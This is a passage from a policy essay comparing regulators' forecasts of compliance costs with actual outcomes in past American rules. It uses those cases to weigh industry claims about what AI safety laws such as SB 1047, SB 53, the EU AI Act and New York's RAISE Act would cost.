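The absence of a complying firm proves much less. No vinyl chloride plant had reached 1 ppm when OSHA set its limit, but exposure was falling quickly, and firms controlled their own reactors, valves and ventilation and had not yet tried several obvious measures. Carmakers could redesign their engines, but they could not make batteries cheaper on their own, and refiners had even less control over biofuel. When compliance depends on a supplier, a customer or an outside certifier, a regulator needs evidence about that party as well as the firm.

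Experts with no stake in the outcome were right about electric cars and encryption, but OSHA's consultant, Snell, was badly wrong about vinyl chloride, probably in part because it got most of its information from plant visits and industry surveys. It could see what firms were doing but could not easily judge what they might do under pressure. The National Academy had a similar problem with cars. At the 1972 hearing, Senator Thomas Eagleton complained that carmakers were citing the Academy's report to support their case when the Academy had relied mainly on them for its data. The security researchers did not depend on Apple or WhatsApp in this way, because the principles of encryption are public and anyone with the training can check the argument. An expert's agreement with a company is therefore stronger evidence if the expert could have found out that the company was wrong.

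It also matters whether a rule demands something contradictory or only something that needs more time and effort. More time will not let a company scan messages that only the sender and recipient can read, or let a developer switch off copies of its AI model on computers it does not control. Most of the other true claims were true only for a while. When OSHA limited hospital workers' exposure to ethylene oxide in 1984, some health experts wanted a limit of 0.1 ppm, but OSHA chose 1 ppm because no method could reliably measure less. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that OSHA was right at the time. Concern about the gas then prompted manufacturers to develop better instruments, and the obstacle largely disappeared soon after the rule took effect.

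## Which rules cost more than forecast?

Sometimes both the regulator and the industry underestimate a rule's cost. The best-documented case is an American accounting law. It is especially relevant to AI because it made companies document their own safeguards and pay outsiders to check them, as many proposed AI rules would.

### Audits of internal controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires a public company's managers to assess each year whether its internal controls work. Internal controls are the checks that prevent or catch errors and fraud in a company's accounts. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also test the controls and give an opinion on them.

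The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, published its forecast with the final rule in the Federal Register (2003). It expected the managers' assessment to cost an average of $1.24 billion a year over three years, or $91,000 a year per company. The SEC assumed that the work would fall by 75% after the first year, which implies a first-year cost of roughly $180,000 per company.

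Eight organisations had complained that the SEC's original estimate was much too low, and Intel said it was too low by a factor of at least 100. Few offered their own figures, and none offered one that would fit companies of every size. The SEC revised its estimate and dropped most of the quarterly checks it had proposed. But the revised estimate left out auditors' fees, partly because a new oversight board would set the auditing standards. It also left out indirect costs, such as companies deciding not to list their shares in the United States.

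Financial Executives International, an association of company finance chiefs, surveyed companies before and after they complied. Compliance Week reports the first forecast below, and Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates* gives the second forecast and the first-year result. The association's *FEI Survey* (2008) gives the last figure.

| | Average cost per company |
|---|---|
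| Forecast for the first year, made by February 2004 | $1.9 million |
| Forecast for the first year, made in July 2004 | $3.14 million |
| First year | $4.36 million |
| Second year | about $3.8 million |
| Third year | about $2.9 million |
| Fourth year | $1.7 million |

Different companies answered each survey, so the trend is approximate. Surprisingly, companies underestimated their own costs even though they had good reason to exaggerate them. They probably did so because they could not know what auditors would demand. The oversight board adopted its auditing standard only in 2004, the same year the companies were making these forecasts.

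The first-year average of $4.36 million was 48 times the SEC's $91,000 forecast, but that ratio overstates the SEC's error. According to Accounting Today, the companies in that survey had average revenues of $5 billion, and the SEC had warned that large companies would pay far more than the average. About $1.3 million of the $4.36 million went to auditors, whose fees the SEC had not tried to forecast.

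SEC (2009), a later survey by the agency's own economists, allows a fairer test. It found that companies subject to both parts of section 404 spent an average of $2.33 million a year after reforms in 2007. Of this, $652,000 was for the auditor's work on internal controls and the remaining $1.7 million or so was for the managers' part. Companies subject only to the managers' part, most of them small, spent an average of $336,000. Just over half of the companies on the SEC's list were subject to both parts, so the overall average for the managers' part was roughly $1 million. That was about ten times the SEC's forecast, even after costs had started to fall.

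These figures have weaknesses too. Few companies recorded the hours they spent on section 404, so finance staff had to estimate them. The baseline is also uncertain, because an older law already required companies to keep adequate controls. The SEC's economists suggest that some companies had not been complying with that law and were catching up. Even if half of the spending went to catching up, the forecast was still too low by a factor of about five.

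The SEC correctly predicted that costs would fall, but it expected a 75% drop in the second year. In the association's surveys, the average cost fell by about 13% that year and by about 60% over three years. Practice helped reduce costs, as did the 2007 reforms, which encouraged managers and auditors to concentrate on the most important controls. A forecast based only on first-year costs would have been much too high for the fourth year.

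In the SEC's survey, 73% of companies said section 404 had improved their controls, although most of those that compared costs and benefits thought the costs were greater. The outside audit remains expensive for companies that are new to it. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that audit fees at 96 companies rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company first needed the auditor's opinion on its controls, then generally levelled off. Nobody can say exactly how much of an audit bill is due to section 404, because auditors check the accounts and the controls together and usually charge a single fee.

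### Software for trains

Positive train control automatically stops a train if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. Congress made it compulsory on many main lines in 2008, weeks after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. The original deadline was the end of 2015.

In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration forecast that positive train control, a system that automatically stops trains to prevent certain accidents, would cost $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion over 20 years, depending on how heavily it discounted future spending. More than half of this was for maintenance, and less than $5 billion was for developing and installing the system. By the end of 2020, when the system was fully in service, the large freight railways had spent more than $10 billion, according to their trade association. Passenger railways had spent billions more.

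On those figures, installation cost at least twice the forecast. The true ratio may be somewhat lower, because the forecast was discounted and the railways' total may include some early maintenance. The railways also supplied the later figures. But the agency had little reason to understate the cost in its forecast, since Congress had already required the system and the agency had itself estimated the costs at about 20 times the benefits.

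Much of the difficulty came from making the system work across companies. American railways run trains on each other's tracks, so one company's locomotives had to communicate with another company's signals, and nobody sold a system that could do this nationwide. The railways had to develop software, obtain radio frequencies and put up thousands of antennas, which needed approval from a different regulator. Congress moved the deadline to 2018, with extensions to 2020. Like many public works, this was a large engineering project, and because its design was specified, the railways had little freedom to look for a cheaper way to prevent collisions.

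### A certificate that nobody would issue

Requiring outside certification can also prevent companies from adopting a safeguard at all. OSHA's 1988 rule on mechanical presses required it, and no certifier ever came forward. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, OSHA had expected the new sensors to cost factories $49 million to $77 million a year and save them about $182 million through faster work. A later review by OSHA (2004) gives the expected savings as $162 million, which would still be at least twice the cost.

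Industry and unions had both recommended outside certification. OSHA modelled it on the systems in Sweden and Germany, where the government certified the equipment. OSHA assumed that American testing laboratories and industry organisations would volunteer to do this instead. In the first 15 years, two organisations briefly showed interest, but neither applied. OSHA had relied on evidence from around 1984 and had not updated it by 1988. Product liability lawsuits had surged in between, which made certifiers' work much riskier.

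In 1976 OSHA gave one factory special permission to use the sensors. The Fabricator reports that no worker there was injured while using them over 26 years. A single factory is weak evidence that the sensors were safe without certification, but it does show that the certification requirement, not the technology, kept them out of other factories. In 2004 OSHA decided to adopt an industry standard that did not require certification. The old rule was still in effect in September 2025, when OSHA published a notice to extend approval for the rule's paperwork.

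A rule that requires outside evaluation of AI models could fail in the same way if the evaluators are liable for whatever they miss.

### Things left out and things that did not work

Forecasters often underestimate a cost because they have left something out. Harrington and colleagues describe a study by Fraas and Lutter of five EPA rules on hazardous waste. For three of the rules, EPA had not counted the cost of handling items such as batteries and fluorescent lamps, because it lacked data and was unsure whether the rules covered them. The rules did turn out to cover them. EPA then exempted these items, saving an estimated $200 million, and Fraas and Lutter take that figure as the cost the forecasts had missed.

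Critics make a similar complaint on a larger scale about Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. They say it was designed for Love Canal and a few other big sites, then grew far beyond that. Even if the cost of each clean-up had been forecast accurately, the whole programme could still have cost more than expected.

The rule limiting hospital workers' exposure to ethylene oxide cost more than the $23.7 million a year that OSHA had forecast, which was no more than a few thousand dollars per hospital. OSHA was about right on the price of the main equipment, but it assumed that hospitals would spend nothing on changing their existing ventilation, and many spent money on it. About three-quarters of hospitals also reduced exposure well below the legal limit, mainly because they worried about long-term health risks and future lawsuits. It is debatable whether that extra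 spending was a cost of the rule, but the overrun was modest either way.

Other rules cost more than forecast because the substitute or remedy worked badly. In 1988 EPA estimated that banning the pesticide aldicarb would cost farmers $135 million. Potatoes accounted for only about 15% of its use, but the substitutes controlled potato pests so poorly that a plant virus spread. The virus alone may have caused losses of more than $100 million. EPA eventually allowed aldicarb again in some places.

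EPA's 1992 programme of stricter vehicle inspections also cost far more than forecast for each ton of pollution removed. The cost per vehicle, including testing, repairs and drivers' time, was only slightly higher than forecast, but the repairs reduced pollution much less than EPA had expected. The total cost is harder to judge because EPA had planned for 56 million vehicles, but Congress stopped it from requiring centralised test stations and only a handful of states adopted the new test.

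Changes in the economy can also make a forecast wrong. In 1989 OSHA gave the owners of tall buildings more choice in how to steady the platforms that maintenance workers use, and expected this to save $1.7 million a year overall. But developers built only 20 to 40% as many new towers as OSHA had assumed. The rule ended up saving at most $600,000 a year and may have cost $400,000. OSHA had relied mainly on a consultant's study from 1983, years before the building boom ended.

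Harrington and colleagues also knew of a car safety rule, requiring a third brake light mounted high at the back of the car, that cost about twice its forecast. They left it out because they were studying only environmental and workplace rules. Limiting the study this way was reasonable, but it kept a clear underestimate out of their totals.

### Is paperwork the problem?

Officials underestimated the cost of reporting and documentation under Sarbanes-Oxley, but not under another SEC rule. Since 2014, companies whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold have had to investigate and report whether the metal came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours, where mines have helped to finance armed groups.

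In its 2010 proposal, the SEC expected its conflict minerals rule to cost $71 million. The National Association of Manufacturers estimated $9 billion to $16 billion. The SEC then raised its forecast to $3 billion to $4 billion for initial compliance, plus several hundred million dollars a year after that. A survey by Tulane University and Assent, a company that sells compliance software, later estimated the first-year cost at about $710 million.

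The SEC's first forecast was therefore too low by a factor of ten, and its final one was too high by a factor of four to six. The manufacturers' forecast was at least twelve times too high. A researcher would list the rule as costing more than expected if they compared the outcome with the forecast in the proposal, but less than expected if they used the one in the final rule.

The final forecast was too high mainly because the SEC expected about 6,000 companies to file reports and only about 1,300 did. The forecast came to $500,000 to $670,000 per filing company, close to the survey's figure of about $550,000. This match is partly luck, since the forecast included suppliers' costs and the survey did not. The rule also became easier to follow. After a court struck down part of it in 2014, SEC staff said most companies would not need the outside audit of their reports that the rule had called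 for.

A monitoring rule in Ontario came closer to its forecast. The province required nine industries to test their waste water intensively and expected this to cost 43.6 million Canadian dollars. It cost 50.9 million, 17% more. The errors for individual industries were much larger but mostly cancelled out. The forecast for metal mines was far too high, while electricity companies paid almost twice what officials had predicted.

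So a rule is more likely to cost more than forecast when the forecaster doesn't yet know what work it will require, or who will decide when that work is good enough. That is a better sign than the rule's reliance on paperwork, which is a poor guide. The SEC estimated the cost of section 404 before the oversight board had written its auditing standard, and the railway agency estimated the cost of a system that nobody had built. An AI rule that required audits before anyone had agreed how to audit a model would carry the same risk. Fear of lawsuits can also raise costs above the forecast, by making companies do more than the rule requires, as the hospitals did, or by driving away the outsiders whose approval they need.

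There is little evidence for these warning signs. They come from about ten cases, several of which people remember because the forecast failed, and most of the overruns had more than one cause. The two expensive rules that most resemble AI regulation, on internal controls and train software, are very different from each other. The warning signs justify checking a forecast for missing items, but not multiplying every estimate for an audit rule by ten.

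### Costs that nobody records

Nearly all of these comparisons count what companies spent on compliance, but a rule can be costly even if nobody spends anything on it. This is the most serious objection to retrospective studies. OSHA's press rule is an extreme example. OSHA forecast compliance costs of at least $49 million a year, and factories spent almost nothing, so a study of compliance spending would show that OSHA had greatly overestimated the cost. But if OSHA was right about the benefits of the sensors, the certification requirement kept factories from saving a net $100 million to $129 million a year.

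The economy-wide models that put the social cost of regulation 30 to 50% above direct spending are meant to include a different kind of loss. A rule that makes electricity more expensive also raises the cost of everything companies make with electricity. People buy less, companies invest less, and the economy grows more slowly. The models add up these effects over many years.

An addition of that size would change some verdicts on past forecasts but not others. Suppose an agency forecast a cost of 100 and companies spent 50. Adding 30 to 50% brings the cost to between 65 and 75, so the forecast is still too high. If companies spent 80, the same addition brings the cost to between 104 and 120, and the forecast is now too low. The agency would still have overestimated what companies would spend, but low spending doesn't prove that a rule is cheap, because it leaves out indirect costs.

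The 30 to 50% figure applies to regulation as a whole. Harrington and colleagues argue that most rules affecting a single industry probably have negligible effects on the rest of the economy. A strict rule on frontier AI could be an exception if many other industries depend on the models it delays.

Hidden costs inside the regulated companies could be much larger. If a steel mill has to stop production while engineers fit a filter, it may report the price of the filter as pollution spending but not the lost output. Researchers try to detect such costs by measuring how much a plant's total costs rise for each extra dollar of reported pollution spending. If there are no hidden costs or savings, the rise should be one dollar. Harrington and colleagues cite two such studies. Joshi and colleagues found increases of up to $12 in the steel industry, while Morgenstern and colleagues found an increase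 of only 80 cents across 11 industries.

The choice between these figures can determine whether a rule appears to have cost more or less than forecast. If an agency expected a rule to cost 100 and companies report spending 50, the true cost would be 600 according to the highest steel estimate and 40 according to the other study. Applying the highest steel estimate would turn almost every known overestimate into an underestimate.

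The studies disagree less than they seem to, partly because $12 is the top of one study's range and 80 cents is the other's overall estimate. The industries differ too. Stopping a steel mill is expensive, while in other industries a new machine may reduce pollution and also save fuel or labour. If a company reports that machine's full price as pollution spending, its total costs will rise by less than the amount it reported. Harrington and colleagues suggest that this may explain the 80 cents.

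Estimates of hidden regulatory costs also depend on the method used. An old, inefficient plant may have high production costs and high pollution spending without one causing the other, and comparing it with a modern plant can make its inefficiency look like a hidden cost of regulation. Morgenstern and colleagues reduced this problem by accounting for lasting differences between plants, so their result is the better guide to a typical industry, although it doesn't rule out large hidden costs in some industries.

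Nobody can apply either figure to an individual rule, because both studies used the same Census Bureau survey as the 1980 study for EPA, and that survey did not link spending to particular rules.

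## What have AI developers said safety rules would cost, and what has happened since?

The biggest fight so far over the cost of an AI safety rule was about SB 1047, a bill California state senator Scott Wiener proposed in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million worth of computing. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor, and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them, in some cases before anyone was harmed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

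### Strong words, few numbers

Some opponents said developers could not comply at all. In May 2024 a coalition of trade associations called the bill's standards "impractical, if not simply infeasible" in a letter that the software industry group SIIA (2024) published. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a letter to Wiener from Rob Sherman, a policy executive at Meta, who objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Mozilla, writing with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, two organisations that support open AI models, complained that developers would have to certify outcomes "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify".

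In Mozilla's version, which is the most precise, a developer can test a model for dangerous abilities but can't honestly certify that it is safe if nobody has agreed which tests a safe model must pass. Even Anthropic (2024), which came to support the bill on balance, described AI safety as a young field where best practices were still the subject of original research. By August, though, the bill let each company decide the details of its own safety plan, which made the missing standards less of an obstacle.

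Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024), a venture capital firm that had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, complained about the expense in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. It said startups would need costly outside lawyers because executives would have to describe their models' risks under penalty of perjury, and that auditors would have no agreed benchmarks to work with. It also objected to the fines, which were 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, those fines would be $10 million and $30 million.

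The firm didn't estimate what compliance would cost, but it predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year and that they would soon include many from startups. It started from three existing models that it said had passed a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied to the computing used to modify a model the bill already covered, and a16z seems to have counted the computing used to train each model from scratch.

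*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had listed only three models above the bill's main threshold of 10^26, one from OpenAI and two from xAI. The list is probably incomplete because it relies on estimates, but it gives no sign that the threshold would have caught many startups. It can't settle a16z's other worry, about startups that modify someone else's large model.

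The most alarming predictions were that companies would leave. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) publicised an analysis by the consultants Encina Advisors, which concluded that substantial parts of California's AI industry would close or move away. CalChamber's account gives the size of one AI-related sector, which in 2023 employed 111,259 people in the state, paid them $24 billion and generated about $1.86 billion in state income tax. It doesn't give the share of the sector that would close or leave, which a forecast would also need.

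In a letter on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren warned that companies might not release models in California. She noted that Meta had recently withheld some models from Europe, and a16z said the same of Meta and Apple. So companies do sometimes hold products back from a market, although Europe's laws differed from SB 1047.

On 21 August, two developers that would have faced the same duties sent letters that reached opposite conclusions. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. It gave no cost figure and named no duty it could not meet. It mainly argued that the federal government, not a state, should regulate frontier models. In a press release preserved by Longterm Wiki, Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, and that the bill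 only asked companies to do the safety tests they had already promised.

Anthropic told Newsom that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". It had asked for changes some weeks earlier, and legislators had made many of them, including dropping a proposed agency that would have issued detailed guidance. Anthropic still worried about short deadlines for reporting incidents and about the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred, but it expected these burdens to be manageable if the state acted sensibly.

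Anthropic's letter is the best evidence that SB 1047 would not have ruined a large developer, because the company was describing its own costs and had listed its objections in detail. The letter is weaker evidence about other companies. Anthropic wasn't speaking for startups, and because it already had the kind of safety plan the bill required, it had less to change than a company without one.

### Europe's €31 billion

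There are more cost estimates for the European Union's AI Act, but most have little to do with frontier models. When the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, it also published a study by the think tank CEPS and two consulting firms. DataGuidance, a legal information service, reported that the study put compliance costs at 17% of total AI investment. *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a report by Mueller for the Center for Data Innovation, predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20% and that a small or medium-sized company with one "high-risk" AI system could pay up to €400,000. The Center is an American think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology.

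Most of the €400,000 was for a quality management system, meaning the procedures and records a company uses to check its own work. CEPS (2021) objected that Mueller had misused its figures. It had estimated that such a system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The €400,000 is presumably the top of that range plus one year's maintenance, which comes to €401,400. CEPS pointed out that only a company with no quality management system would pay the full amount, and only if its AI counted as high-risk.

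This dispute was about the baseline. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff had left quality management out of their total because most companies making AI systems already had it. Mueller included it, but also said that the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would count as high-risk. A law that added 17% to the cost of every high-risk system and nothing to the rest would raise total AI spending by 1.7% if high-risk systems made up a tenth of that spending, and by 8.5% if they made up half.

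*What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* discussed the Center for Data Innovation's analysis and criticised the Commission's. The Center later accused its critics of personal attacks and repeated its claim that the Commission had massively underestimated the cost.

Mueller's forecast covered the five years after 2021, but the EU didn't enact the law until 2024, so more than half of that period passed before companies had a law to comply with. The figure has stayed in use anyway, and appears in the title of The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE has since put the cost at about €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. That is roughly half the €6.2 billion a year that Mueller's total implies. Both forecasts cover thousands of companies across the economy.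 The 2021 proposal also came before ChatGPT, and the EU added its main duties for general-purpose models later, so Mueller's total is weak evidence of what those duties cost.

American trade groups have produced similar totals for state laws. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a forecast that Colorado will lose 40,000 jobs by 2030 because of its AI law, and warns that the country could lose up to 713,000 if the law's effect on productivity spread nationwide. These figures are hard to reconcile, because Colorado has less than 2% of the US population and a proportional national loss would be more than two million jobs. In any case, the law is about discrimination by automated systems, and a developer could comply fully without doing anything about catastrophic risk.

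### Two forecasts for frontier developers

At least two forecasts, one from supporters of stricter rules and one from a critic, give small numbers for the largest models.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what the European Parliament's version of the AI Act would cost the developer of a general-purpose model. The Future Society is a non-profit that wanted the EU to adopt tougher requirements than those being negotiated at the time. The analysis started with three months' salary, at San Francisco rates, for five extra staff (two researchers to test models for dangers and three legal and operations officers). It assumed that a model trained with ten times as much computing would take a third longer to evaluate. It then added the European Commission's figures for documentation and quality management, and the fees of outside evaluators, which it estimated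 from interviews and from costs in other regulated industries.

| | Model trained with 10^24 operations | GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | Model trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €457 million | €1,993 million |
| Extra internal evaluation | €0.36 million | €0.51 million | €0.64 million |
| Outside evaluation | €0.10 million | €0.16 million | €0.41 million |
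| Documentation and quality management | €0.36 million | €0.36 million | €0.36 million |
| Total compliance cost | €0.82 million | €1.03 million | €1.41 million |
| Share of investment | 1.34% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

The percentages are low partly because the investment figures are high. The Future Society counted the full price of the chips and other hardware as an investment in a single model, and this hardware made up about 90% of the total for GPT-4. If the developer used the same hardware for four models and split its price equally among them, GPT-4's compliance cost would rise from 0.22% of the investment to about 0.7%, which is still small.

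The more serious problem is that the estimate leaves out some costs. The Future Society excluded measures that it thought companies would take anyway, such as training models not to produce harmful speech. It also assumed that five extra people would be enough to show compliance. It allowed for a second outside evaluation in case the model failed the first, but not for the cost of dealing with what the evaluators found, which might mean retraining the model, releasing it late or not releasing it at all. The Future Society called its figures "back-of-the-envelope calculations".

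Will Rinehart, a critic of New York's draft Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, works at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he asked leading language models to read a draft of the act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The models' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart described the first-year burden as roughly one full-time employee.

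This looks more like a reason for lawmakers not to worry about compliance costs, though Rinehart presents it as a reason to worry. Rinehart's earlier article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), quotes hourly pay rates from $56.40, which California's economists used for a mix of clerks, compliance officers and lawyers, to $395 for contract software engineers. The first year of compliance would cost $60,000 to $158,000 at the lowest rate and at most $1.1 million at the highest. The draft applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train, so even the highest figure is about 1% of the training cost of the cheapest model covered.

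It is hard to tell whether this method overestimates or underestimates the work, because nobody has checked such answers against the hours companies actually worked. In the earlier article, Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to answer as a compliance officer and compared their answers with official forecasts. One test used a federal proposal that developers report on their most advanced models every quarter. The official forecast works out at 333 hours per company, while the estimates were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude.

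Rinehart concluded from this and two Californian rules that official forecasts were probably too low, while admitting that all the estimates are "heroic". But the 333 hours come from dividing an official total of 5,000 hours by 15 companies, the largest number that officials thought the rule might cover. If the rule covered only five companies, the same total would be 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's answer. Even a clear gap would show only that two forecasts differ.

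A supporter and a critic of regulation, using different methods and studying different bills, both put a frontier developer's direct cost of compliance at around 1% of the cost of a model, or much less. This makes it hard to believe that writing safety plans and hiring evaluators would ruin such a company. But SB 1047's opponents mostly warned about liability, delay and companies leaving, and neither forecast includes any of these. The draft of the RAISE Act would also have forbidden developers to release an unreasonably risky model. If that ban had kept a $100 million model off the market, the loss could have been a hundred times the highest paperwork estimate.

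### What legislators took out

After the veto of SB 1047, several states tried again with less demanding bills. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a shift away from liability and towards transparency. Opponents still objected to the cost. In a September 2025 article for a16z, *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) wrote that many state AI laws imposed costs outside the state that "far outweigh local benefits", and named the proposals in California and New York as examples.

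California's SB 53 became law that month. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by technology companies. The changes to outside checks are the easiest to follow, and the table's account of them comes mainly from CSIS.

| Bill | Status | Outside checks on developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Compulsory audit |
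| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Legislators added a compulsory evaluation in July 2025, then removed it. Developers only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | Compulsory in the first version, optional in the final one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved in 2026 | Compulsory audit once a year |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal | Under negotiation in December 2026 | Compulsory audit once a year, and an evaluation of catastrophic risks every 120 days |

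Other expensive or contentious provisions were dropped too. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to be able to shut a model down. Both laws now apply only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, which exempts nearly all the startups a16z was worried about.

These changes make it very hard to use the new laws to test the old warnings. If SB 53 turns out to be cheap to comply with, that won't show that a16z was wrong about SB 1047, which was stricter. Rinehart's estimate has the same problem, because New York removed the compulsory audits after Rinehart had used language models to analyze the draft. If developers now spend less than 1,070 hours a year on the RAISE Act, the missing audits might be the whole reason.

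The EU's rules changed as well. The final AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, but lets them do it themselves. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, asks for outside evaluation. Industry said this went beyond the Act, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who helped to draft the code, said that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final version of the code exempts a developer from outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption sensibly addresses the problem that blocked OSHA's rule on mechanical presses, where no certifier ever came forward.

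### Anthropic against OpenAI and Google

The clearest recent split between developers is over the Massachusetts proposal. Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that independent reviewers would assess whether a frontier model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property. The reviewers' findings would be public, but the state could not use them to stop a company from developing AI.

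Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI opposed it, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* groups Google with OpenAI. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared Illinois's yearly audit to a car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers. He said the Massachusetts reviews would be more like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months.

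The fees are unlikely to matter most. The Future Society put the cost of one outside evaluation of a very large model at about €410,000. Three a year would cost €1.2 million, or 0.06% of the roughly €2 billion invested in the model. If Fowler is right that these reviews would be far more thorough, and each one cost ten times as much, the total would be €12 million a year, or 0.6%. A developer with several such models would pay several times as much, but it would also have invested several times as much.

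OpenAI's more important claim is that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks that worry legislators. Even a short delay can cost more than the reviews. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a year, releasing it a week late costs about $19 million in revenue, besides whatever harm the model would have prevented that week. But Ryan's account of the proposal includes no requirement that a release wait for a review. OpenAI might mean that the reviews would occupy the same staff who prepare releases, or that no company would release a model just before a public report on its dangers. Either is possible, and a legislator could reasonably ask OpenAI which it means and how many weeks it expects to lose.

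OpenAI also said that different state rules would cause confusion and that it would prefer other states to copy Illinois. This is a reasonable objection to the Massachusetts proposal, which would go further than the existing laws. It is less convincing against the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center found use the same scope, definitions and core duties.

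OpenAI now recommends a state law with a compulsory audit. In 2023, according to CSIS, the company called for governments to license powerful models, and a year later it opposed SB 1047. It never said that audits were unaffordable, so it hasn't contradicted itself on cost. But its position on regulation has changed a good deal in three years, and changes in compliance costs probably explain little of that.

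Anthropic doesn't favour every strict rule either. In October 2026 somebody leaked a bill that the company had drafted, and safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise it. Still, Anthropic would have to pay for the Massachusetts reviews like everyone else, so its support for them suggests that it, at least, expects to afford them.

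The proposal may never take effect. Mendelsohn (2026) explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the Senate put it into an economic development bill, and that the House version contains nothing about frontier AI. If the two chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027, the bill will fail, and there will be no chance to see which developer was right.

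### Less than a year of evidence

No proper before-and-after study has checked any of these forecasts, and most can't be checked that way. SB 1047 never took effect, the EU replaced the text whose costs The Future Society had estimated, and New York rewrote the draft that Rinehart had used. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, so developers have not finished their first year under it. A good study would need a forecast for the final text, developers' spending before and after the law, and a credible baseline. In the meantime, developers' statements to investors could be a useful check, as they were for the oil companies that described the same fuel rule differently to regulators and shareholders.

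Even the cost of SB 53 isn't settled yet. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, examines questions that California still has to answer as it puts the law into practice, including how detailed a developer's safety framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. A three-hundred-page framework would cost far more than a ten-page one. As with the American rules on internal controls, the cost may depend less on the law than on what officials later accept as good enough.

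SB 53 does not seem to have halted AI development. Singer and colleagues note that AI made striking advances in mathematics and coding in the year after the law passed. But this is a weak test of the claim that regulation slows innovation, because the law mostly lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose what they do. The American Enterprise Institute has called this kind of mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That assessment is noticeably more favorable than Rinehart's of the RAISE draft, but a different author wrote it, and the laws had become lighter by then.

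Delayed or restricted releases will be hard to interpret too. Anthropic chose to restrict access to its Mythos model in April 2026, after the model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities. In June the federal government barred people who aren't US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. A researcher who only counted restricted releases in 2026 might wrongly blame California for both restrictions.

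Much of the spending would also have happened anyway. CSIS reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have all agreed to let a federal agency test their models before release. It also cites a study by Oxford researchers who found that companies' published safety frameworks already matched much of the EU's code. A law that requires a written framework would probably add little to these companies' spending. But in 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that only three of seven leading developers reported substantial tests for dangers such as models helping with biological or cyber attacks. Requiring such tests could be a real expense for the other four, unless they were already running tests that they didn't report.

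Opponents of state laws can point to at least one case of actual, rather than forecast, compliance costs. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) describes PerceptIn, a startup whose compliance costs exceeded $344,000 per project, more than double what it spent on research and development. The company went out of business about two months before the article appeared in January 2026. Its case shows that compliance can be a heavy burden for a small company. But SB 53 can't have caused the failure, because it wasn't yet in force and its revenue threshold would have exempted a small startup.

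## What do AI safeguards cost when measured, and is the cost falling?

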